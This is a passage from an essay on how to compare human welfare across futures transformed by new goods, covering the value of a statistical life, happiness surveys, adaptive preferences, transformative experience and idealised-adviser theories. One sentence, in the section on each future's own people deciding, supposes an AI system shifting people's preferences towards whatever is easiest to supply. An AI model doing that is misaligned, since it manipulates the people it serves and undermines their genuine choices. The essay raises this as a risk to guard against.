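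Savers have a harder task, because the formula depends on what they expect a dollar to be worth to them later, and new goods can change that. In the horse and phone economy, a person with 4 coins and nothing to buy but horses has a utility of 0.8. Extra money adds utility at a rate of 0.04 per coin, so a year of life is worth 20 coins to her. When phones arrive, her utility rises to 1.33, but extra money now adds 0.11 per coin because she has something better to spend it on. A year of life is then worth only 12 coins to her, so she will pay less for safety even though she is better off.

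The formula accounts for this if people expected phones. They would have saved more to buy them, which would have lowered the interest rate enough to offset the fall in the VSL. If nobody expected phones, the interest rate would not have changed, and an economist using the formula would conclude that utility had fallen by 40 percent.

Trammell replies that such surprises cause no bias if people's expectations are right on average. Savers only need to predict how much they will want to spend when the new goods arrive, not what the goods will be. Even that is hard to predict for goods they cannot yet conceive of. The formula may also err in the other direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. If people saved for decades against a catastrophe that never came, dollars lost their value to them faster than they expected, and the formula overstates their gains.

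### Comparing one generation's utility with another's

A saver compares a dollar she spends now with a dollar she spends later. To compare 1940 with 2024, Trammell and Jones in effect treat the country as one person who lived through all 84 years. But the youngest of Costa and Kahn's men from 1940 would have been 102 by 2024, and people with different tastes had taken their place. No one ever made a trade between those two generations that would show how much a dollar meant to each. Trammell notes that young men expect to earn more as they age, which he thinks makes his estimate of growth too low. Correcting for age still would not give the generations a common unit.

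The difficulty is easier to see when comparing countries. Broughel reports an estimate by Viscusi and Clayton Masterman that the average VSL is around $100,000 in Ethiopia and more than $16 million in Norway. Since the VSL is *W* divided by *m*, this 160-fold gap could mean that Norwegians' lives are 160 times better for them, that a dollar means 160 times less to a Norwegian, or some of both. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2012), in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously*, argue that the gap reflects the value of money. They assume people value their own lives equally and use the VSL to estimate how much more a dollar matters to the poor. Trammell and Jones instead estimate the changing value of money from interest rates and treat what is left as a change in the value of life. Without the interest rates, their data would fit Courard-Hauri and Lauer's assumption equally well.

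### Death as the zero point

If the utility of death is set at zero, the claim that lifetime utility rose sevenfold means that people now have seven times as much to lose by dying. But they can have more to lose either because life has become better or because death has come to seem worse. Suppose that people rate the rest of their earthly lives at 10 and expect a heaven worth 8, so they would lose 2 by dying. Their grandchildren enjoy life just as much but expect nothing after death, so they would lose 10. Measured lifetime utility has risen fivefold even though nobody's life has improved. Trammell and Jones acknowledge this possibility in a passage that *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes, and they add that people may also have become keener to stay alive for the sake of others.

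A society could even raise its score by teaching its children to dread death. Suppose constant worry lowers the value of their lives from 10 to 6, but they now rate death at −14 instead of 0. They would lose 20 by dying instead of 10, and would demand twice the pay for dangerous work. Interest rates need not change, so an economist would report that lifetime utility had doubled. People who accepted death would score badly, however much they enjoyed being alive.

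Trammell doubts that a single explanation accounts for the whole gap between his estimate and the conventional one. He thinks utility probably grew faster than economists believe, but finds it plausible that people also became more squeamish about death for unrelated reasons. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need evidence of how good people's lives are that doesn't depend on their fear of death.

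### Asking people how their lives are going

The obvious way to get such evidence is to ask people how good their lives are. In a common survey question devised by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, people imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them on step 0 and the best possible life for them on step 10, then say which step they are on. The children who learned to dread death would probably put themselves on a low step.

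Answers to such questions suggest much smaller gains than the VSL does. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people report more happiness than poorer people at any one time, but that a country's average happiness does not reliably rise as the country grows richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor 2026) defends an updated version of this claim, about trends over at least a decade. O'Connor and Easterlin examined up to 123 countries and found no significant link between long-run growth in income and in happiness. Even their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of economic growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. In Nigeria, GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell.

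Critics, including the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, have found a positive link between income and happiness. O'Connor replies that many of the studies supporting them reflect recessions and recoveries, when the two move together. He also treats 13 formerly communist countries separately, because their surveys began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. This is reasonable, but it sets aside cases in which income and happiness rose together.

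The paradox is also a narrow claim. O'Connor says that happiness rose over long periods in most countries, but didn't rise more where GDP grew faster. A new good that reached many countries at about the same time could have made people everywhere happier without creating a link between happiness and GDP growth. And if GDP growth is as poor a guide to living standards as Trammell and Jones believe, we should expect its link with happiness to be weak.

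Easterlin's own explanation was that people's standards rise with their incomes. They get used to what they have and compare themselves with neighbours who are getting richer too, so they end up no happier. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. Another explanation, rescaling, is that people do become happier but grade their lives more strictly. The "best possible life" at the top of the ladder improves as the world does, so a person must be happier than before to report the same step.

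### Are people grading more strictly?

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) estimated how happy Americans would be if rescaling were the right explanation. They used polls that asked people where they stood on the ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. In 1959, Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they placed themselves at 6.81 on average, but put their 1959 lives at only 5.92. If they remembered 1959 correctly, they were now rating the same life 5.92 instead of 6.58, so each step in 1964 represented 11 percent more happiness than in 1959. The 1964 average of 6.81 would then have been about 7.6 on the 1959 ladder.

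Prati and Senik linked such comparisons up to 2008, with a small correction for faulty memory. The corrected figure rose to about 2.5 times its 1959 level assuming only the top of the ladder moved, and roughly doubled assuming the whole ladder shifted upwards. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. Reported satisfaction showed no clear trend once they allowed for changes in the surveys.

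The finding depends on how accurately people remember their past feelings. To measure the error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how they had felt. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points too low on average. Prati and Senik assume that the error is no larger after five years, and support this with a British test in which people recalled their income equally well after one year and after two. But people can look up their income, unlike their past feelings. If the error over five years were about three-quarters of a point, the upward shift of the ladder would disappear. Easterlin thought people made this kind of mistake. He suggested that when people are asked about their past happiness, they think of their smaller house and older car, and judge by today's standards how they must have felt.

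Rescaling does help with some odd results. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. With Prati and Senik's correction, their satisfaction fell, which is much easier to believe. But bad times can also show up in the raw answers. *The Happiness Crash of 2020* (Peltzman, 2026) documents a sharp drop in the happiness Americans reported during the pandemic, and most of that drop lasted through 2024.

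Harrison, in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses a test that doesn't rely on memory. If the scale has stretched, a given event should move people fewer steps than it used to, just as a table measures shorter with a stretched tape. In German data from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five major life events on reported happiness fell by about 35 percent. Harrison infers that present happiness may be up to 50 percent higher than people report. This inference assumes that the events matter as much to people as they did in 1991, but losing a job, for example, could plausibly hurt less than it once did.

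Harrison's earlier attempt shows how hard such tests are to interpret. In *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a forum post he later withdrew, he argued that if people were rescaling, low reported satisfaction should become a weaker predictor of leaving a job or a partner. He found no weakening. But commenters pointed out that if each step on the scale now covers more happiness, a drop of one step might make people more likely to leave, and that divorce had probably become easier.

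There is also evidence against rescaling. A researcher replying to a question in *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes a study by Prati and Senik in which Germans chose, from nine drawings, the one that best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the years. Their choices closely matched what they had reported at the time. The researcher concluded that people generally keep to one scale, since otherwise the errors in their memories would have had to match the changes in their scales.

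Prati and Senik accept that no study has yet separated rescaling from the treadmill and that both may be at work. Some rescaling seems likely, because most of the people they surveyed thought their own idea of a 0 or a 10 had changed. Its size is much less certain, and "2.5 times as satisfied" also assumes that every step on the ladder stands for the same amount of satisfaction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) points out that nobody knows the form of the relationship between reported scores and the underlying feeling. The scores do contain information, though. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that a single number for a person's feelings predicted better than a set of social and economic facts, and was clearly linked to whether people later left the situation they were in.

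### What respondents can say about goods they lack

Before his illness, Rothschild might have put himself on step 9 of the ladder. He would have been comparing his life with the best one he could imagine, which included neither antibiotics nor web search, so his answer would not have shown how much those goods could add. If Prati and Senik are right about a ladder with a fixed bottom, its top was about 2.4 times as high in 2008 as in 1959. An American who reported a perfect 10 in 1959 would then have been at about step 4 on the 2008 ladder.

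Discovering that life could be better can also lower a person's score without harming her. "Shifts in subjective well being scales" opens with a question about someone who rates her life at 8 out of 10, then has an experience that convinces her that her life could be far better than she had thought. She now feels she is at 8 out of 50. If she converts this faithfully to the old scale, she must answer 2, though her life has not become worse. A survey taken just after the arrival of a wonderful but scarce new good might therefore record a fall in satisfaction. The survey answers would look the same under the treadmill explanation, but the fall would then be real, because people who had been content would now feel deprived.

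The VSL has a similar limitation. The engineers who never heard of the design program would demand danger pay that reflected their lives without it. An economist could detect what they were missing only by comparing them with people who had the program, and only if the program made a noticeable difference to a whole life.

### Applying these measures to the future

Both the VSL and life satisfaction let each generation judge its own life by its own tastes, so nobody has to guess what Americans of 1940 would have thought of a smartphone. This is attractive when earlier and later tastes conflict, though whoever shapes the later tastes also influences the result. Broughel complains that regulators who rely on the VSL consult only people now alive and may overlook the preferences of future generations. But an evaluator can only forecast what danger pay future workers would accept or how they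 would answer a survey.

Trammell and Jones suggest that any benefits of AI that GDP misses may appear in a rising VSL. Economists could check this after people had lived with the technology for some time. To forecast the rise beforehand, they would have to know how much the technology would improve people's lives, which is what the evaluator wanted to learn from the VSL. The forecast would also have to be very accurate, since an error of one percentage point a year in either the VSL's growth or the interest rate changes the result by a factor of 2.3 over 84 years.

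She could instead assume that lifetime utility will continue to grow at its past rate of 2.3 percent a year. But that assumption would give the same score to a future in which people keep inventing new goods and to one in which somebody has stopped them.

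## Choosing whose preferences count when the goods change people

An evaluator choosing between two futures needs more than each generation's judgment of its own life, because people in one future may disagree with people in the other about which is better.

Suppose she compares a familiar future, in which people have plenty of today's goods, with a transformed one built around goods nobody has tried yet. She imagines describing both futures as fully as she can to three groups: people alive now, people who would live in the familiar future, and people who would live in the transformed one. Each group scores both futures out of 10. The table gives invented scores for three cases.

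| Case | Future | Score from present people | Score from people of the familiar future | Score from people of the transformed future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Familiar | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| | Transformed | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Each prefers its own | Familiar | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| | Transformed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Each prefers the other | Familiar | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| | Transformed | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Each group has its own scale, so the evaluator can compare the two scores from one group but not scores from different groups. If one group gives an 8 and another gives a 7, the first group is not necessarily better off.

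When all three groups prefer the transformed future, she can rank it higher without deciding whose preferences count. Antibiotics would have passed this test, because Rothschild would have wanted them and nobody who has them wants to go back. But agreement doesn't prove that the transformed future is better, since leaded petrol would also have passed as long as drivers didn't know of the harm.

When each future's people prefer their own, the familiar future has a two-to-one majority, made up of its own people and present people, but this counts much the same tastes twice. The two groups agree largely because familiar goods have not changed people's tastes. The people of either future would say the evaluator chose well if she picked theirs, so their approval gives her no reason to pick one over the other.

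If the people in each of two possible futures would prefer the other one, whichever future a decision-maker picks will disappoint the people who live in it. Perhaps each group knows the faults of its own world and has only heard the other described. If so, better information might bring them into agreement. But people may also tire of what they have, in which case moving them to the other future would make them want to move back.

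### The cost of living when tastes change

Economists face a smaller version of this problem when they measure the cost of living. They usually ask how much income a person needs today to be as well off as she was before. If her tastes have changed, her old and new utility numbers represent different rankings, and there is no set way to compare them. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, attribute this to consumers not choosing their tastes. Their purchases show which goods they prefer given the tastes they have, but not which tastes they would rather have.

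In a 1968 essay, Fisher and Shell replaced the question with one that can be answered. They held a person's tastes fixed at what they are now and asked how much income she would need at today's prices to be as well off as she would be with her old income at the old prices.

The measured change in the cost of living can depend heavily on which tastes the economist holds fixed. Suppose a music lover used to spend 80 percent of her music budget on concerts and the rest on recordings. Twenty years later the proportions are reversed, concerts cost twice as much and recordings cost half as much. Assume that, under either set of tastes, her budget shares would not change with prices. By her old tastes, the cost of music has risen by 52 percent, since 2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 is 1.52. By her new tastes, it has fallen by 34 percent. If prices and tastes both changed steadily, a statistical agency that kept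 updating its weights to match her spending would report no change, which is wrong by either set of tastes.

Baqaee and Burstein use the later preferences and, citing Fisher and Shell, argue that these are more relevant to policy when comparing different dates. The choice also matters for a whole economy. Measured American productivity, counting labour and capital together, grew by 60 percent from 1947 to 2014. It would have grown by 78 percent if the country had kept its 1947 mix of industries, but spending moved towards industries that improve slowly. If people moved their spending only because they had become richer or their tastes had changed, the gain was 47 percent by their later preferences.

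Some statisticians prefer a compromise between the tastes of the two periods. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) explains that certain standard indexes correspond to such intermediate tastes. It is hard to see whose preferences these indexes represent, since there may never have been anyone with those tastes.

Using later tastes makes sense for an official setting this year's pension, because the pensioner has to live with the tastes she has now and no one needs to compensate the person she was twenty years ago. But in that case the later tastes are also the present ones. For an evaluator looking forward, the two differ. The evaluator should listen to present people if the tastes that count are those of whoever is alive at the time of the decision, and to later people if they are those of whoever will live with the result. Which later people there are also depends on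 the decision.

### Steps that each look like an improvement

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) looks for a way to compare lives without picking one set of tastes. He assumes that people's tastes lean towards what they already have, meaning that if someone used to life A prefers life B, she will still prefer B once she is used to it. On this assumption, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. He then asks whether a series of changes could lead people back to where they started, even if they approved of each change by the tastes they had at the time. If it could, people might feel that things were always improving and yet end up no better off.

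A simplified version of his example with two goods shows why habit can prevent this. Suppose a person cares more about whichever good she is used to having more of, so that she approves a change exactly when

(old concerts ÷ new concerts) + (old recordings ÷ new recordings) < 2

She starts with 8 concerts and 2 recordings a year.

| Change in concerts and recordings | Sum | Does she approve? |
|---|---|---|
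| From 8 and 2 to 6 and 4 | 1.83 | yes |
| From 6 and 4 to 4 and 9 | 1.94 | yes |
| From 8 and 2 straight to 4 and 9 | 2.22 | no |
| From 4 and 9 back to 8 and 2 | 5.00 | no |

She would refuse to jump straight to 4 concerts and 9 recordings, but she gets there willingly in two steps. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 always have a product below 1, so every change she approves must raise the number of concerts multiplied by the number of recordings. Here that product goes from 16 to 24 to 36. She can never return to the start through steps she approves, because the product would have to fall.

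This suggests a way to break the tie when the people in each future prefer their own. The person used to 8 concerts and 2 recordings prefers her life, and the person used to 4 concerts and 9 recordings prefers hers. But a chain of approved steps leads from the first life to the second, and none leads back, so von Weizsäcker proposes to treat the second as better in that sense.

His theorem for the general case needs several conditions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the goods or in a person's tastes can't reverse a clear preference. People must always prefer more of everything. With two goods, indifference curves, which join combinations a person likes equally, must not meet more than once if they belong to different tastes. With more than two goods, he also assumes that whenever someone can improve her position in two steps, she could also do so by way of some mixture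 of the starting point and the end point.

A second theorem assigns every combination of goods a score, such as the number of concerts multiplied by the number of recordings, so that a chain of approved steps leads from one combination to another exactly when the second has a higher score. The theorem requires that no chain of approved steps return to its starting point, and that the combination a person eventually settles on at given prices not depend on her initial tastes.

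Von Weizsäcker gives an example of what can happen without the extra conditions. Imagine only three possible ways of life, A, B and C.

| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Someone used to A wants B, and still prefers B to A once she has it. The same is true of moving from B to C and from C to A. Her tastes lean towards what she has, as the theorem requires, yet she ends up back at A after approving every step. The example has no mixtures of A, B and C for her to pass through. Whole futures may be more like these separate options than like amounts of concerts and recordings, since a society can't always adopt half of a new way of life.

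Preferences are more likely to run in circles when people tire of what they have. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls such tastes "anti-adaptive". These people may be the ones in the table who always prefer the other future, and someone could lead them back and forth forever by offering them what they want.

Even if a series of steps that a person approves one at a time never leads back to where it started, it can still make her steadily worse off. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects to the further assumption that people would rather begin such a series than stay where they are. The assumption is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco, even though a smoker may approve every cigarette by the tastes she has at the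 time.

Vanberg also worries about how a government would use the ranking. If 4 concerts and 9 recordings are truly better, an official might skip the intermediate step and impose them on people who would refuse the direct change. This would be an odd use of von Weizsäcker's theory, since he wants to defend individual freedom, but a ranking of end points is compatible with it. A government that took the steps seriously would have to let people refuse each one.

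Von Weizsäcker thinks most people would vote against many new products that they later buy in large numbers. He cites Steve Jobs as someone who saw that customers' preferences would change after a launch. He concludes that a society that settled everything by majority vote would stagnate. That seems too strong, since elected governments have paid for many things their voters had never used. But if he is even partly right about habit, people surveyed today will tend to favour the familiar future, whatever the merits of the unfamiliar one.

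### Contentment with too little

Von Weizsäcker calls tastes that lean towards the familiar "adaptive preferences". Philosophers mostly use the term for a more worrying tendency to stop wanting what one can't have, which the political theorist Jon Elster described in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox is content without some grapes because he can't reach them and has decided that they are sour. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the wants have shrunk to fit what the society offers. He distinguished this tendency from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might.

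In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen discussed a 1944 survey that asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine. Of the men, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the women, although there was no reason to think the women were healthier. Sen inferred that the women had learned to regard poor health as normal. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme what they were missing, after which they demanded better.

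Measures based on satisfaction have the same problem. The National Research Council considered a cost-of-living index that would track the price of staying equally satisfied. If people got used to every improvement, the index would show inflation in good times, because they would need more and more goods to feel the same. In bad times it would eventually show prices falling, as people learned to be satisfied with less.

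Sen and Nussbaum concluded that evaluators should look at what people can do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy, get an education and take part in politics. Nussbaum listed central capabilities for this purpose. Her list would have helped the women in Andhra Pradesh, whose needs were familiar to outsiders. But people write such lists using the concepts they have now, so a list that covers old deprivations may still omit goods that a transformed future makes possible.

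The argument can count against either future. People in the familiar future may be content without new goods because they have never had a chance to want them, like the engineers who had never heard of the design program, while those in the transformed future may have adjusted to living without privacy or close friends because they had to. An evaluator who can dismiss anyone's contentment as mere adjustment can override anyone she disagrees with, so she needs evidence beyond the contentment itself.

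One way to test whether people are indifferent to something only because they can't have it is to offer it to them. If the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them, he was probably indifferent only because they were out of reach. The test is ambiguous for a new good, because people who want it after using it for a month may only have formed a habit.

### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul asks whether anyone can rationally choose to have her tastes remade. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. The change is painless but irreversible, and it would give her great strength and speed, unfamiliar senses and immortality. All her friends have done it. They tell her that they love their new lives and would never go back, but that a human can't possibly understand what it is like to be a vampire.

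Becoming a vampire would teach someone something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that one can happen without the other. A first taste of Vegemite is a new experience for most people outside Australia, but it probably doesn't change their core preferences. Paul's main real-life example of an experience that does both is having a first child.

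Her argument is roughly this. A person choosing rationally in the usual way gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by the outcome's likelihood, and picks the option with the highest total. The value of life as a vampire depends largely on what that life is like. The person can't know this before becoming a vampire, so she can't give the outcome a value. Even if she could, she would still have to decide whether to use her present preferences, which may include an aversion to drinking blood, or the vampire's preferences, which won't.

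Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped bring up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that if such a person does know what it is like, she has already had the transforming experience. Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman found that people judge untried things by drawing on similar things they know. A shopper who has eaten red and green grapes can make a reasonable guess about yellow ones. Such guesses get worse as the resemblance fades, and they may be useless for predicting what a new sense would be like.

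Other critics would trust the friends, since a person doesn't need to know what being a vampire is like if she knows that nearly everyone who tries it is glad. Sarah Moss has pointed out that such statistics may not apply to a particular person. Suppose half of all women call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't treat the 50 percent as her own chance. The would-be vampire may likewise belong to a minority who are less likely to be glad, without knowing it.

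People who have tried both options can still misjudge them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that the National Research Council describes, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which still hurt. They remembered the longer trial as less painful, and most chose to repeat it, even though it had caused more pain in total.

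Even accurate testimony does not resolve the conflict of tastes. The vampires are glad by vampire standards, just as the people of the transformed future prefer their own world. If people who turned down the same offer are equally glad to have stayed human, the would-be vampire again faces the second case in the table.

Paul herself suggests that a person can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who she will become. She then doesn't have to assess the value of the life itself, and some people do seem to choose to have children or emigrate this way. But discovery is a good enough reason only if she already has grounds to think that the new life won't be terrible. Nobody would want to discover what it is like to be eaten by a shark, for example. Wanting to discover is also one of her present preferences, so the suggestion gives someone without that curiosity no reason to become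 a vampire, however good the life would be.

### Adding up a person's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a different solution in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who must decide together. Each self scores an option by its own tastes, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total:

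value of an option = *a* × past self's utility + *b* × present self's utility + *c* × future self's utility

A person who doesn't know what her future self will like can still do the calculation by averaging over the tastes she might end up with. Pettigrew thinks her past selves can have a claim too, for instance if she now benefits from sacrifices they made.

In an example that leaves out the past self, staying human scores 10 with both the present self and the human she would remain. Becoming a vampire scores 2 with the present self and 14 with the vampire. If the future self gets a weight of *c* and the present self gets 1 − *c*, staying human is worth 10 and becoming a vampire is worth 2 + 12*c*, so she should become a vampire if *c* is more than two-thirds.

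The answer also depends on the scales. Doubling the vampire's scores would leave the vampire's own ranking unchanged, but becoming a vampire would be worth 2 + 26*c*, and a weight of just under a third would be enough. To put both selves on a common scale, someone would have to find a difference that matters equally to both, such as the difference between a mild and a severe toothache. That might work for a person before and after she has a child, but it is less promising for a vampire, who may feel pain quite differently.

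A future self who is easy to please creates a further problem. Suppose a drug would make a person rate every day at 100. Giving her future selves a high weight would then favour taking it, however empty her days would be. Under Pettigrew's approach, she can avoid this by giving less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones. But that brings back some of the bias towards the familiar, and someone has to decide how different a self's values must be before it gets less weight.

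### From one person's choice to everyone's

Some of this carries over to choices for a whole society. A government that cannot know what a transformed life is like has the same problem as the would-be vampire, and earlier and later tastes conflict in the same way. But a society is better placed in one respect, because it can let some people go first. If a thousand volunteers try a new way of life, everyone else can compare them with people who didn't, which Paul's lone chooser can't do for herself.

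Volunteers for such trials are likely to be unusually curious, so their reports may mislead everyone else in the way Moss describes. A small trial also can't show what happens when everybody joins. The students who would pay to have TikTok taken away from their whole university had all chosen to use it, and a thousand vampires among millions of humans would live very differently from vampires in a world with no humans left.

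The reasons for accepting a risk apply less well when a parliament decides for everyone. A person who becomes a vampire out of curiosity risks her own life, but a parliament that transforms everyone for the same reason also risks the lives of people who voted against it and of children who could not vote. Some citizens may value the discovery enough to accept that risk, but they can't consent for the others.

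People not yet born raise a problem that doesn't arise within one person's life. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, the familiar and transformed futures would contain entirely different people. The woman who becomes a vampire can ask what she owes her later self, but a person in the transformed future isn't a later version of anyone in the familiar one. She also can't complain that the choice made her worse off, because she would never have existed otherwise.

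Pettigrew's weights are also much harder to justify here. A person has a fairly natural reason to give her future self some weight, since that self will be her or someone closely connected to her. Weights between a living voter and an unborn stranger have to come from a view about justice. Giving each person equal weight would let later people decide nearly everything, since there may be far more of them. It would also give a government reason to choose the future with the most satisfied inhabitants, even if everyone now alive dreaded it.

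### What each rule would get wrong

An evaluator could follow present people's preferences, ask each future's own people whether they prefer it to the alternative, require all three groups to agree, or add up weighted scores. The table applies these four simple rules to the three cases.

| Rule | All agree | Each prefers its own | Each prefers the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people decide | transformed | familiar | familiar |
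| Each future's own people decide | transformed | accepts both | rejects both |
| All must agree | transformed | no ranking | no ranking |
| Weighted scores | transformed | depends on weights and scales | depends on weights and scales |

If present people's preferences decide, the evaluator will tend to reject futures that are attractive mainly for things people have not yet learned to value, such as the listener's pleasure in comparing old recordings. She may also choose a future that present people want and later people hate, because people can overrate untried goods as well as underrate them. A solid advantage of the rule is that nobody can get a future approved by promising to change people's minds afterwards.

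If she relies on the preferences of each future's own people, she takes new ends seriously, but she will also accept any future that reliably makes its people approve of it. A government could produce that approval through schools or drugs, and an AI system could produce it by shifting people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to supply. She can guard against the worst cases by asking whether the inhabitants had alternatives, and whether they would still approve if they learned how they came to their views. These checks don't help her choose between two futures that pass both of them.

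Requiring agreement between groups leads to the fewest bad approvals. It would have allowed antibiotics, and it would block a future that only its own conditioned inhabitants liked. But it leaves many pairs of futures unranked, and change continues even when the groups can't agree. The default then happens, though it may be a drift towards something that no group would have chosen.

Weighted scores move most of the disagreement into the choice of weights and scales, where readers are less likely to notice it. They tempt report writers because they always produce an answer, but an evaluator who uses them should at least show which reasonable weights would reverse the result.

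Either mistake could also last without anyone complaining. If present people wrongly reject a transformed future, the people who live in the familiar one may never miss it. If they wrongly accept it, its inhabitants may no longer want to go back, even if the law lets them. An evaluator who requires agreement can at least record the pairs of futures she could not rank, so that later people can reconsider them.

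## Asking what people would want if they knew the goods

Present people may disagree with the people of a transformed future only because they don't know its goods. An evaluator could therefore ask what present people would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Philosophers call these wants idealised preferences. The evaluator would still defer to present people, but would correct for their ignorance. This approach suits goods that people can imagine but haven't tried, since a person can usually try one without changing much. It suits goods that no one has yet conceived of less well, because a person may have to change a great deal before she can know them.

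### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a simple version of this test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who know both. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) explains that Mill thought only the feelings and judgement of experienced, competent people could measure the quality of a pleasure. If nearly all of them prefer one pleasure even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, Mill counts it as higher in quality. Someone who wouldn't trade her phone for any number of horses is making this kind of judgement.

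Mill also applied the test to whole ways of living. He thought few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. But the people who refuse have never been animals, so they know only one of the two lives. An evaluator who compares an ordinary life with a radically altered one faces the same problem. Nobody alive has known the altered life, and people who grow up in it will not have known the ordinary one. Only people who moved from one to the other would know both, and they would judge their old lives from memory, with new tastes.

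People who have lived two kinds of life can correct a mistake about one without having to rank it above the other. For example, many able-bodied people expect that life as a paraplegic would not be worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find that it is.

Some people choose a lower pleasure over a higher one after experiencing both. Mill thought they had lost the capacity for the higher one, often because they had no time or opportunity to exercise it. That is sometimes true, but an evaluator could use the same explanation to dismiss any judge who disagrees with her. Defenders of an altered life could say that anyone who came back from it had lost the capacity to enjoy it, and defenders of ordinary life could say that anyone who stayed had lost the capacity to enjoy ordinary life.

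### An adviser who knows everything

When no real person knows both lives, philosophers can imagine one who does. Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and John Rawls in the twentieth considered defining a person's good as what she would want if she foresaw the consequences of her choices. But an informed person has different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and does not want to look them up.

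Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by making the informed person an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. A has an interest in whatever A+ would want A to want, and something is good for A if it would satisfy such an interest.

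In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to choose clear liquids, even knowing how much Lonnie would dislike drinking them. Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts.

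This addition helps with an objection that David Enoch raised in 2005, quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern Branwen's *Against utilitarianism*. If wanting something is what makes it good, it is hard to see why wants formed with better information should count for more. Enoch uses the analogy of a watch. People have a reason to keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would achieve nothing.

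Railton has a good answer in Lonnie's case, because clear liquids would cure his dehydration whatever anybody wanted. His answer is weaker when a good brings a new end with it. An informed Rothschild might come to love comparing recordings of one symphony, but this may show only that the Rothschild of 1836 could acquire that taste, as he could presumably have acquired many others.

Railton also saw that informing someone may change the preferences an observer is trying to measure. He thought this called for caution and a theory of how much the information disturbs those preferences. Lonnie could learn about dehydration with hardly any change to his character, but learning what it is like to live with unfamiliar senses might change most of what the adviser cares about.

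### Two lives in one mind

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that the approach is unworkable because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts a choice between ice creams with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give someone new tastes, but each of those lives develops some sensibilities and stifles others. Rosati thought that an adviser able to appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

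Suppose the adviser lives the two lives one after the other. A number from 0 (wholly ordinary) to 1 (wholly altered) describes her tastes, and she prefers the altered life whenever the number is above 0.5. She starts at 0, and each life moves her tastes two-thirds of the way towards those of the people who normally live it.

| Order in which she lives them | Tastes after one life | Tastes after both | Life she prefers |
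|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, then altered | 0 | 0.67 | altered |
| Altered, then ordinary | 0.67 | 0.22 | ordinary |

She ends up with the same experiences in both cases, but her verdict depends on which came last.

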